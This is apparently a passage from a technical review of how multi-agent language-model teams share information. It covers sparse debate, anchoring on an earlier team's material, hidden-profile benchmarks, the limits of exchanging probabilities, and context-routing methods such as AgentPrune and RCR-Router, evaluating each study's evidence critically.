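Debate beat the independent vote by 2.7 points with the weakest model, matched it with the middle one, and did slightly worse with the strongest. This fits the inequality, although three models are too few to establish a trend. On coding, though, even the weakest model scored lower with debate (60.9%) than alone (63.9%).

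Ma and colleagues designed CONCAT to keep the useful exchanges. It groups agents that gave the same answer, picks the most confident agent from each group, and lets only these leaders read one another's answers. It then removes the links that it predicts will help least. CONCAT took 42% to 56% less time than full debate, but its average accuracy ranged from 0.7 points lower to 0.7 points higher, depending on the model. With Qwen2.5-14B, removing links at random instead gave 85.8% accuracy, versus 86.0% for the full method.

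The prediction assumes that a confident teammate who disagrees is the most likely to correct an agent. Ma and colleagues found that a score based on confidence and disagreement ranked a helpful exchange above an unhelpful one 74% to 86% of the time. Some of that success is guaranteed, because a teammate with the same wrong answer cannot correct the agent. A confident teammate who disagrees can also mislead an agent that was right, and the score cannot distinguish this from a helpful correction.

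These experiments support using sparse debate to save tokens. Fixed and random links usually leave accuracy about the same or slightly lower. The clearest gains in accuracy came from Gou and Liu's trust-weighted links, which relied on a check of the agents' reasoning, so the check may have helped as much as removing links did.

### Material from an earlier team

Relevant material can narrow a team's thinking even when nothing in it is wrong. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave teams material from another team that had already worked on the same software design task. Each team had five Claude Sonnet 4 agents with different personalities, who worked separately and then combined their ideas.

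The experiment ran each of ten tasks 20 times under each of seven conditions. Depending on the condition, a team received the earlier team's full transcript, its list of trade-offs, its design document, the options it had rejected, its code, an unrelated technical document, or nothing. Preliminary and follow-up tests brought the total to over 2,700 runs. Another copy of the model read each team's discussion and counted how many of the task's known trade-offs it covered, such as whether to build a component or reuse an existing one.

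The rate limiter and Kubernetes operator tasks show how much the effect varied. A rate limiter restricts how often users can send requests, and a Kubernetes operator manages software running across many machines. With no added material, teams covered 3.3% of the trade-offs for the rate limiter and 47.5% for the operator. The table shows how each kind of material changed coverage, in percentage points. The last column gives the average across all tasks except the rate limiter.

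| Material | Rate limiter | Kubernetes operator | Average of the nine other tasks |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Transcript | +55.8 | −21.9 | −11.5 |
| Code | +33.3 | −15.0 | −7.8 |
| Design document | +15.8 | −15.0 | −7.3 |
| List of trade-offs | +17.5 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Rejected options | +66.7 | −4.4 | +0.3 |
| Unrelated document | +35.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 |

Teams with no added material nearly always built the standard rate limiter without discussing alternatives. Any added text, even an unrelated document, made them consider more options. Transcripts lowered coverage on all nine other tasks, and the drop was statistically significant on five. Of the study's 60 comparisons with teams that received nothing, 11 showed a significant drop, all with transcripts, code or design documents. If the material had made no difference, about three comparisons would have been significant by chance, counting both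 rises and drops.

Vigraham attributes the drops to anchoring, which means giving too much weight to an idea because one has already seen it. The main evidence is that the unrelated document caused no significant drop on any task, though it should have if the harm came simply from having more to read. Teams covered less with the transcript than with the unrelated document on all nine tasks, by an average of 13.5 points.

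The study doesn't report how long the documents were, which weakens this control. If the transcripts were much longer than the unrelated document, their length could account for part of the difference. Length is a harder explanation to support for the design documents, which were polished summaries and still lowered coverage on all nine tasks. Anchoring therefore seems the better explanation. It differs from overload because the harm comes from what the material proposes.

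Lower coverage may not mean a worse design, either. A team that receives working code might reasonably spend less time discussing decisions the code already settles. Vigraham measured how widely teams explored, not whether their software worked, and notes that a team can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### Can a trial run predict the effect?

Vigraham recommends running a task without added material to see how many trade-offs the team covers. According to the study, adding material will help if coverage is low and will probably hurt if it is high. This is based on a correlation of −0.82 across the ten tasks between coverage without material and the largest improvement that any material produced.

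That correlation depends almost entirely on the rate-limiter task. The published figures for the other nine tasks give a correlation of about −0.23, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few tasks. The rate limiter's score is also less certain than the others, because Vigraham had to revise its list of trade-offs, which at first didn't match the words the agents used.

The calculation also uses the baseline, which is coverage without the material, twice. The improvement is coverage with the material minus the baseline, so an error in the baseline also changes the improvement. Suppose a team would normally cover 40% of the trade-offs but happens to cover 45% in the trial without material. Its baseline is then 5 points too high, and the measured improvement from every kind of material is 5 points too low. Such errors create a negative correlation between baseline and improvement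 even if the material has no effect.

The effect of giving teams material reversed when one task was repeated. In the main experiment, teams designing a cache (a store for recently used data) covered 54% of the trade-offs without material, and the transcript lowered coverage by 6 points and the code by 5. When Vigraham ran the task again, teams without material covered only 44%, and the transcript raised coverage by 3 points and the code by 9.

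Vigraham also tested the prediction by telling teams which design to use. For a system that schedules jobs across many machines, this cut coverage without material from 27.5% to 10.5%. According to the prediction, added material should then have helped, but its average effect stayed close to zero. Across eight versions of two tasks, the correlation was only −0.07. Vigraham concludes that material can break a model's habits but not override its instructions. The original correlation may instead have come mostly from one unusual task, a simpler explanation that fits the results equally well. The comparison between the transcript and the unrelated document is more reliable because it doesn't use the trials without material.

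### Less connected scientific communities

Philosophers studied a similar question about scientists before language-model agents existed. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* describes four hypothetical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that might be better or worse. Their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two researchers above 50% try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck both trials give slight evidence against it.

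If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them tries the new treatment again, so they never discover the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would still have been about 56% and they would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. Groups settled on the better treatment more often when each researcher saw only two neighbours' results than when everyone saw all the results, but they took longer. Among all possible networks of six researchers, the share of possible links in use predicted reliability better than any other common measure of network structure.

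*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. In the original, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the sparse network's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, researchers in the sparse network settled on the right answer every time, compared with 99.1% of the time in the fully connected one. However, the sparse network took an average of 1,977 rounds to settle, while the fully connected one took 20.

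Sparse networks therefore helped noticeably only when the group was small, the evidence was scarce and the options were nearly equal. The abstract of a 2016 preprint of the reply describes reducing connections as "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published abstract omits this. The simulation results are somewhat more favorable to sparse networks than that phrase suggests, since fully connected networks were never better at finding the right treatment in Zollman's model. In most conditions, they reached the same accuracy much faster.

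Both results are consistent with the rule that more information can't hurt an ideal team. The simulated researchers in Zollman's model interpret the evidence correctly, but each always uses the treatment that currently looks best, and none considers how much the others could learn from another trial. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that stubborn or more exploratory researchers would solve the problem without the delay. In a related model, researchers sometimes tried the option they thought was worse, and when they did this often, fully connected groups did better than sparse ones.

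Coding agents could face the same problem when choosing between a familiar workaround for a rare crash and a new fix they have tested only a few times. If they all see the fix fail two tests by chance, they may all drop it. To prevent this, the team could hide some results from some agents, or share every result and assign one agent to keep testing the fix until there is enough evidence to judge it.

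## What is lost when information is withheld

The main argument for full sharing is that an agent can't use a fact it never received and may not know to ask for it, whereas an agent with too much to read may still find the fact it needs. Newer long-context results suggest that better models lose less accuracy to surplus material. But by the data processing inequality, even an ideal reader cannot recover a detail from a message that left it out.

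### Facts that matter only in combination

Psychologists study this problem in human groups using tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling its members' private facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of such tasks for agents. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

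| Destination | Known to all four agents | Known to one agent each |
| :- | :- | :- |
| West City | A bridge leads there, and the hotels are ready with supplies | The river is just below the bridge (agent 1). A dam upstream is about to release water (agent 2). |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and the town offers shelter and volunteers | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel (agent 3). A massive fire is blocking the supply truck (agent 4). |
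| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school is usable but lacks privacy | Nothing |

Based on the shared facts alone, North Hill looks like the worst choice. But the private facts imply that the dam's water will probably flood the bridge and that the fire has probably closed the tunnel, which would leave the driveway to North Hill as the only safe route.

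None of the private facts is alarming by itself. If a teammate asked whether the bridge was passable, agent 1 could honestly answer that the river hadn't reached the bridge. Agents that exchange opinions instead of facts can therefore all be sensible and still choose West City.

Shared facts are also more likely to come up than private ones. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of mentioning any given fact it knows. At least one of the four mentions a particular shared fact 94% of the time, but all four private facts come up only 6% of the time. The agents will then mostly repeat the evidence for the wrong answer.

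### The HiddenBench results

HiddenBench tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on 65 tasks. Nobody told the agents that their teammates had different information. After discussion, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best teams ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 67.1%, compared with 98.1% for a single agent running on the same model with all the facts. Teams running on GPT-5 Nano did not improve through discussion.

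People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, and people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts, so it was better than people at using the facts and worse at pooling them.

Li and colleagues then varied the discussion on the same three tasks to find out where it went wrong.

| GPT-4.1 team | Correct after discussion |
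| :- | :- |
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what has been said each round | 10.0% |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
| One agent has instructions to disagree | 49.2% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

The last row is some of the best evidence for full sharing. With the same model and tasks, forcing the agents to disclose everything raised accuracy by 73 points. The resulting accuracy was higher than the 73.3% that single agents scored with the same facts, perhaps because the team also discussed them. Telling agents to share everything worked only half as well as forcing them to, so a designer who wants full sharing should probably have a program broadcast the facts. The summaries didn't help because they could only repeat what the agents had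 already said.

More discussion did not reliably help. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with five rounds to 23.3% with 15, then fell to 13.3% with 20. Larger teams also seemed to do worse. Discussion added 35 points with three agents and less than one point with seven. But the tasks differed between team sizes, and there were only five tasks for each team size above four, so the tasks could explain the difference.

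### What HiddenBench leaves out

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and the researchers kept the 57 that it solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only one agent's share. They wrote three more tasks themselves and adapted five from studies of people. The selection therefore favored tasks that a fully informed agent could solve, at least for GPT-4.1. It doesn't explain why teams failed to close the gap by talking, but it means that 80.7% and 30.1% are not estimates of what agents lose in ordinary work.

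HiddenBench also hardly tests overload. The evacuation task has only 11 short facts, so an agent that receives all of them has little to read, and full sharing was bound to look good if the agents could reason at all. A test comparing the harm of withholding with the harm of overload would have to place the four private facts within something like the bus team's thirty pages.

Withholding information also does less harm in most tasks. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided descriptions of patients and disasters among agents, giving each agent one category of clinical information or the facts relevant to one organisation, such as a hospital or a transport authority. They scored the team on a question about the case and on how well it reconstructed the full description. When all the information was reliable, dividing it lowered the reconstruction score by about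 34% compared with an agent that had everything, but lowered accuracy on the question by only 7% to 12%.

This result can support either selective sharing or telling every agent everything. A team can evidently answer many questions without most of the facts its agents fail to pass on. But the missing facts may matter to the next question, and a test with only one question won't measure that loss. If the city later asks the bus team about winter timetables, a note that was good enough for the first report may no longer be enough.

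### Messages that cannot carry the answer

HiddenBench shows that teams lose information, which can happen in several ways. Chu and Shen distinguish three requirements for a message to be effective. Its form must be able to carry what the receiver needs (sufficiency), the sender must include the right things (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilization). In the evacuation, the agents could write anything they liked and used the facts well once they had them, so the main failure was in selection.

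The earlier connector example, in which one agent knows what a customer ordered and another knows what the warehouse sent, is a failure of sufficiency. Both agents estimate a 50% chance of a match for all four combinations of connectors, so exchanging estimates doesn't help them learn whether the shipment matches the order.

Chu and Shen measure the loss by comparing the uncertainty that remains after each kind of message. Let $Y$ be the answer, $S$ what all the agents know, $U$ their private evidence and $P$ their exact probabilities. The loss from reporting probabilities instead of evidence is

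$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P) - H(Y \mid S, U),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty left about $Y$. For the connectors, the first term is one bit, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss, and the second is zero. The probabilities lose everything.

With other evidence, nothing is lost when agents report only their odds. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault. All three agents see this result, which puts the odds of a fault at 3 to 1. Each agent also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3 and reports 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects for that and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, the same result as someone with all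 the raw readings would calculate.

Each sensor reading is evidence of a fault whatever the other readings are, unlike a connector type, which means nothing without the other type. The facts about the river and the dam are closer to the connector types. Across nine settings between these extremes, the formula predicted to within 0.03 bits how much worse a team with the larger Qwen model did with probabilities than with the evidence.

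Probabilities still carry more than bare recommendations, as a worked case from *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* illustrates. Three fair coins each count as +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third coins and Bob sees the second. The chance that "yes" is the right answer is

$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

Suppose the coins are +1, −1 and +1, which makes the chance 45%, so the best answer is "no". Alice can't predict the terms that involve Bob's coin, so she starts with 70%. Bob infers from this that her first coin is +1 and replies with 55%. Alice infers from the drop that his coin is −1 and works out 45%. If they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice says "yes", Bob says "yes", and Alice learns nothing, because Bob would have said "yes" whichever value his coin had. They end up with the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases, however many times they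 exchange answers.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate. When pretrained language models solved a maze together, they often did no better by stating probabilities than by naming their preferred moves. Correcting the probabilities for each model's typical errors consistently helped. When the underlying facts are short enough, passing them on is safer because it avoids both problems.

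### A sender that cannot know what to send

Chu and Shen's lookup task illustrates a failure of selection. One agent had a repair manual that gave a yes-or-no service decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and another agent knew which code had come up. The agent with the manual either had to send its message without knowing the code or received the code from the other agent first. Messages could total at most 64 tokens, too few to list the whole manual entry by entry. The table gives results for the larger Qwen model on 100 cases.

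| Who chooses what to send | Needed entry arrived | Correct answers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A program, sending as many entries as fit | 29 | 74 |
| The agent with the manual | 19 | 69 |
| The agent with the manual, after hearing the code | 100 | 100 |

The needed entry usually didn't arrive, but the receiver could still guess between two options, so the 74 correct answers make the program look better than it was. The agent did worse than the program mainly because it sent fewer entries than would fit. When everyone knew the code from the start, both arrangements gave 100 correct answers, so the whole difference came from not knowing what the receiver needed.

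In theory, asking becomes more valuable as the source grows. A one-way message must grow in proportion to a table of yes-or-no entries if it is to answer any possible question about them. With 1,024 entries, a question takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices can identify any entry, and the answer takes one more bit.

But a compact message can remove that advantage. When a program compressed the whole manual into a short code, even 64 entries fitted within 64 tokens, and the receiver answered all 50 sampled cases correctly, as it did when it asked first. A table of 1,024 entries fitted within 256 tokens, but the receiver had trouble using it. In this test, mentioned earlier, the receiver got only 22 of 25 cases right until it had more room to reason. When it asked first, it got all 25 right without the extra room.

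A team that withholds information to save computation can end up using more if its agents then have to ask for what they need. On the largest table, the exchange that began with a question used about 42,600 tokens of computation per case, while reading the full coded table used about 5,100, because three agents had to reason instead of one.

Selective sharing that relies on questions also depends on agents asking them. A small Gemma model left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, often by sending an empty message. It got 35 cases right when it was supposed to ask first and 37 when the program sent whatever fitted. It was right in all 16 cases where both the code and the entry reached the final reader.

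A tight limit on message length can also cause relay loss, even when agents know what matters. In a discussion version of the connector task, orders also specified a capacity and a temperature. Three facts were relevant, but the first speaker had 21 tokens and guidance to send at most two. The required temperature was missing from 40 of 60 discussions with the larger Qwen model. The team got seven cases wrong, and in all seven the final reader lacked a fact it may have needed. When each agent had 32 tokens and could send four facts, all 60 answers were right.

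### Training agents to share and ask

If agents fail because they don't say what they know, training might fix it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained three small models on a simple game in which the team has to pick the option with the highest total rating, but each agent sees only some of the ratings.

Since the game is simple, a program can calculate how much each message helps. It calculates how likely each agent should think the correct option is, given what that agent has seen and heard. If a message raises that probability from a quarter to a half for two listeners, each has gained one bit of information, so the message earns two bits of reward. Repeating a known rating earns nothing, and inventing one is penalized. The program scores a question by how much a truthful answer would help, and it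 separately rewards agents for using the ratings they have received.

The researchers then tested the models on tasks they had not trained on, including HiddenBench.

| Model | HiddenBench accuracy, before → after | Private facts disclosed, before → after |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 75.0% | 68.5% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% → 71.9% | 24.5% → 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% → 40.0% | 9.9% → 15.3% |

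Training narrows the gap, but even the best trained model failed to share about a quarter of its private facts. Some of the improvement seems to come from rewarding useful messages, because training Qwen3-8B in the same game on the final result alone raised its score only to 67.3%. With Gemma, however, training on the final result alone reached 41.2%, slightly better than the method that rewards useful messages.

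The two Qwen models started with almost the same accuracy, even though one disclosed nearly three times as many private facts. Disclosure alone therefore can't explain the scores. They probably depend on which facts come up and whether anyone acts on them.

Chen and colleagues' separate analysis of conversations from three of the tests supports this. The share of conversations in which agents ignored a teammate's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%, and the share in which they went ahead without a needed clarification fell from 36.4% to 32.0%. The share in which they withheld information stayed at about 18.6%. The agents seem to have become better at listening and asking, but only slightly more open. All three models are small, and the method only works when a program can calculate each fact's value, which is rarely possible in real work.

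### Answers sent without their reasoning

An agent also withholds information when it sends a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The shorter message saves tokens, but the receiver cannot check the conclusion. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, studied this in five kinds of three-agent team working on mathematics, general questions and code. They labelled each sentence the agents wrote as an answer, reasoning, a check, a reference to a teammate's work, or a statement that nothing had changed. They then removed one kind at a time before teammates could read the messages.

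Removing reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one in 5.7% of cases, the highest rate among the five types of content. Removing references to teammates had the second-highest rate, 4.8%. Removing answers, however, corrected more mistakes than it caused. This is consistent with the risk that agents copy answers they see, since an agent that sees only a teammate's reasoning has to reach its own conclusion.

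The effects differed greatly between teams. Removing reasoning lowered the mathematics score by 18.6% in a team whose agents had assigned roles and worked in turn, but raised it by 18.1% in an otherwise similar team without roles. Removing checks hurt performance on some mathematics tests and improved it in some debates about code. The published figures may be relative changes, since some would push a score above 100% if they were percentage points, so their direction is more informative than their size.

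In Chun and Ahmed's study, removing reasoning changed the average score across the five teams by less than 2 in at least five of the six combinations of model and subject, and sometimes raised it. These averages don't fully support their conclusion that leaving out reasoning and checks significantly harms performance. Reasoning seems to help some teams and hinder others.

The researchers also required agents to include reasoning, checks and references in their messages, and sent back any message without them. This corrected 48% to 71% of the answers that the removals had made wrong, depending on the model and subject. It also corrected 4% to 30% of the answers that the team had got wrong both with and without the removals. But they applied the requirement only to failed cases. Some of those might have been corrected by any second attempt, and the test could not measure how many right answers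 the longer messages would have made wrong.

### Cognition and Anthropic

Companies that build agents disagreed publicly about how much information agents should share. In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised developers against using teams of agents that work in parallel. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One misunderstands its assignment and makes a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match. Giving both agents the original request helps, but they may still choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's work.

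Yan drew two rules from this. The first is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of what an agent did. The second is that every action contains unstated decisions, and agents that can't see one another's decisions will make conflicting ones. A summary rarely lists these decisions, since the agent may not have noticed making them, so a better summary can't easily prevent this relay loss. Yan preferred a single agent that does everything in one context, and accepted that very long tasks would need some compression.

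A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a team that did nearly the opposite. A lead agent splits a question among helpers, which search in separate contexts and return condensed findings. On the company's internal test, the team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which the helpers could look up in parallel.

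That gain is weak evidence for keeping contexts separate. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about four times as many, so teams used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. The comparison also did not include a team whose helpers could read one another's searches.

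The same account includes examples of both harms. Early agents distracted one another with too many updates, apparently a case of overload. But when the lead agent sent short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated work on current supply chains. Anthropic also warned that teams are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context, and cited most coding as an example of work with few parts that can be done in parallel.

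The companies disagreed less than their advice suggests. Yan was writing about agents that build parts of one product, and Anthropic about agents that gather facts. Two agents searching for facts can each work without seeing the pages the other has read, because neither changes anything the other depends on. Yan even approved of helpers that only answer questions, since their searches don't fill the main agent's context.

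Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, recommends starting with one agent and dividing work only where the parts need different information. For example, an agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons for its choices. In one experiment with a separate planner, programmer, tester and reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The guide recommends a separate context when a side task produces more than 1,000 tokens that are mostly irrelevant to the main task, such as a customer's order history when the question is about a technical fault.

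Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when helpers report only to a lead agent, critical details often disappear after several handoffs. For example, if a helper checking security finds a flaw that affects another helper's design review, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. For research in which one agent's findings should redirect another's search, the guide recommends a common store that all agents can read and write. Agents sharing a store may, however, duplicate work or keep responding to each other's notes without making progress.

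*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) revises Yan's earlier position and reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one task, with only one of them writing code. A second agent reviews the code, and this worked best when it shared no context with the first. The reviewer found an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe. Yan explains that a reviewer without the history has less to read and is free to question instructions that the coding agent had accepted. The first reason is overload and the second is closer to anchoring, but Yan gives no figures for a reviewer with the full history, so the size of either effect is unknown.

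When the reviewer lacks information, another agent still needs the full context. The programming agent has to compare the reviewer's complaints with the user's request, or the two agents can loop without making progress or do work the user didn't want.

When a cheaper model at Cognition gets stuck and consults a stronger one, it passes on its entire context, because a weaker model can't reliably judge what the stronger one needs. If that context is missing something, such as a file the first model never opened, the stronger model should tell it to read the file and ask again. Yan lists how to transfer context "without drowning the receiver" as an unsolved problem.

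Much larger teams now use shared stores. In November 2026, Anthropic described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. A formal proof suits this arrangement because a program can check each step and an agent can use a teammate's result without reading how it was proved. Software has fewer parts that agents can check and reuse this way. Earlier that year, Anthropic had groups of agents build a fantasy game using a shared forum and code repository, and observed that coordination becomes much harder once agents depend on one another's work.

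## Methods for choosing what each agent sees, compared with full broadcast

Withholding information does little harm if a program can pick out what each agent needs. The overload argument's fourth premise is that a program can do this with acceptable overhead. In the earlier condition $c > (1-r)g + k$, a good selector preserves nearly all of the useful gain ($r$ close to 1) and adds little overhead ($k$ close to 0). Some selectors follow rules fixed in advance, and others judge each item as the team works.

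### Subscriptions and learned links

MetaGPT, a simulated software company, uses the simplest kind of rule, where each role subscribes to certain documents in a shared pool. An agent starts work only when every document it depends on has arrived. The architect, for example, waits for the product manager's requirements and can mostly ignore the tester's reports. Hong and colleagues also let agents fetch other documents from the pool, so an agent can work around a missing subscription if it knows what to look for.

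Subscriptions add almost no overhead, but the designer has to know in advance what each role will need. This is realistic when each role's document feeds the next role's work. It is harder for the bus team, whose writer may need the notes on depot leases, depending on what the city asks.

AgentPrune and AgentDropout learn which links between agents to keep. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduced AgentPrune.

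1. Give every possible link a weight between 0 and 1.
2. Draw several communication graphs at random, with heavier links more likely to appear, and have the team answer practice questions using each graph.
3. Raise the weights of links that appeared in high-scoring graphs, while favouring simpler patterns of links.
4. Remove the links with the lowest weights and use the remaining graph for all later questions.

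*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first uses such weights to remove the least connected agents from each round, then retrains the weights and removes links. The table gives average accuracy over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

| Model | One agent | Unpruned team | AgentPrune | AgentDropout |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.16% | 65.72% | 66.51% | 68.70% |
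| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.99% | 90.76% | 90.81% | 91.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.06% | 92.69% | 93.25% | 93.72% |

Removing links alone raised the score by less than a point over the unpruned team with every model. AgentDropout raised it by 3 points with the smallest model and about 1 with the others, but part of that gain may come from having fewer agents rather than from telling each agent less.

On a general knowledge test, AgentPrune matched the accuracy of other team designs for $5.60, compared with $43.70 for the others. A method that learns which links between agents to keep still has to beat removing links at random, which proved a strong baseline in debates. When Zhang and colleagues randomly removed 10% to 30% of the links among four GPT-3.5 agents, accuracy rose by up to 2.83%.

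In these tests every agent saw the whole question, so cutting a link rarely hid a fact from anyone. But in the evacuation task, the same procedure could cut off the only agent that knew about the dam. Because the graph is fixed, that agent would stay cut off even on questions where it had the deciding fact.

### Scoring each item for each reader

*RCR-Router* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) selects individual items instead of whole links between agents. Its method, role-conditioned context routing (RCR), uses a shared memory of short records, such as facts, plans and tool results. Before an agent acts, a program chooses which records that agent sees, taking its role into account.

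1. It sets the agent's budget at 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. A small network makes this choice, trained with a reward for good results and penalties for tokens and time.
2. It discards any record longer than the budget.
3. It scores each remaining record's relevance from 0 to 1, given the agent's role, the stage of the task and the record's age.
4. It ranks the records by relevance divided by length and goes down the list, adding each one that still fits.
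5. It compares the total relevance of this set with that of the single most relevant record, and passes on whichever is higher.

Suppose the bus team's writer has a budget of 1,024 tokens and the memory holds five records, with invented scores and lengths.

| Record | Relevance | Tokens | Relevance per 1,000 tokens |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Outline of the report | 0.8 | 200 | 4.0 |
| Charging costs | 0.7 | 350 | 2.0 |
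| Range, with the footnote on mild weather | 0.9 | 600 | 1.5 |
| Ticket prices | 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Depot leases | 0.3 | 900 | 0.33 |

The program adds the outline and the charging costs, which leaves 474 tokens. The record on range needs 600, so the program skips it and adds the ticket prices. The depot leases don't fit either. The three chosen items have a total relevance of 1.6, which beats the range record's 0.9, so the writer gets them. Replacing the charging costs with the range record would have given a total of 1.8 in 900 tokens. The writer therefore misses the footnote in the range record, even though the scorer rated that record highest. The record would have fitted in a budget of 2,048 tokens.

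Step 5 prevents worse mistakes. If the memory held only a 1,000-token record with relevance 0.9 and a 50-token record with relevance 0.1, the ranking would put the short one first and leave no room for the long one. The comparison in step 5 picks the long one instead. This procedure always reaches at least half the best possible total relevance, by a standard result on packing problems. But adding up scores treats the records as independent. The records about the river and the dam might each get a low score, although together they rule out the bridge.

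Liu and colleagues tested RCR on HotPotQA, ALFWorld and WebShop, with agents running on GPT-5 mini. HotPotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one article, and answers are scored out of 100. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, and in WebShop agents must find a product that fits a request. The researchers kept the agents and the memory the same and varied the rule for choosing records.

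| What each agent receives | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop (0 to 1) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The whole memory | 74.6 | 59.1% | 0.565 |
| A fixed selection for its role | 76.1 | 62.2% | 0.616 |
| Records in order of arrival, up to its budget | 76.5 | 62.3% | 0.612 |
| The best keyword matches | 78.2 | 63.1% | 0.617 |
| RCR's selection | 83.6 | 67.3% | 0.653 |

Fixed selection by role is the closest test here of a subscription like MetaGPT's. It beat full sharing but gained much less than RCR on HotPotQA and ALFWorld, and did no better than filling the budget with records in the order they arrived. Selecting by role therefore seems to help little unless the program also evaluates each record.

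### Where RCR's gain comes from

The full-sharing runs used an average of only 5,100 to 9,800 tokens in total, split across three or four agents. The gap therefore cannot be due to a full context window, and length alone is also an unlikely cause.

Training explains some of RCR's gain over full sharing. Its scorer was trained on 800 to 1,000 recorded runs per benchmark, and the agents that read everything had no comparable training. Keyword search, which uses a standard formula and needs no training, achieved 40% to 59% of that gain. The scorer also learned to give low scores to records that later evidence contradicted. Removing those records protects agents from errors rather than from overload.

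Liu and colleagues' results at different budgets are the strongest reason to doubt that agents gained by reading less. The table shows scores, with average token use in brackets.

| Budget per agent | HotPotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 512 tokens | 71.1 (2,420) | 60.5% (2,210) | 0.603 (2,580) |
| 1,024 tokens | 76.8 (3,120) | 64.6% (3,130) | 0.632 (4,150) |
| 2,048 tokens | 83.6 (3,630) | 67.3% (4,300) | 0.653 (5,910) |
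| 4,096 tokens | 82.0 (5,850) | 67.1% (6,640) | 0.649 (9,740) |
| No selection (full sharing) | 74.6 (5,100) | 59.1% (6,820) | 0.565 (9,780) |

With the largest budget, RCR used at least about as many tokens as full sharing and still kept most of its lead. HotPotQA's memory averaged only 3,200 tokens, so a budget of 4,096 must often have fit every record. The order of the records may have helped, since RCR ranks them. The runs may also have differed in some other way, because a selection from a memory can't be longer than the whole memory. The number of tokens can't explain most of the 9-point lead on HotPotQA.

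A second round raised the full-sharing agents' HotPotQA score from 74.6 to 81.2. RCR reached 85.0 with two rounds, so its lead shrank from 9 points to under 4. The full-sharing agents evidently had most of the facts they needed and used them better on the second attempt.

The study gives two HotPotQA scores for the same fixed budget of 2,048 tokens, 81.2 in one comparison and 83.6 in another, so differences of a point or two mean little. The advantage over full sharing is larger than that and held up with other models. For example, a router trained on GPT-5 mini's runs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 78.9 to 85.1. A better test of overload would keep the memory in RCR's order, remove the contradicted records, and compare scores with and without the irrelevant ones.

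### Gates on writing and reading

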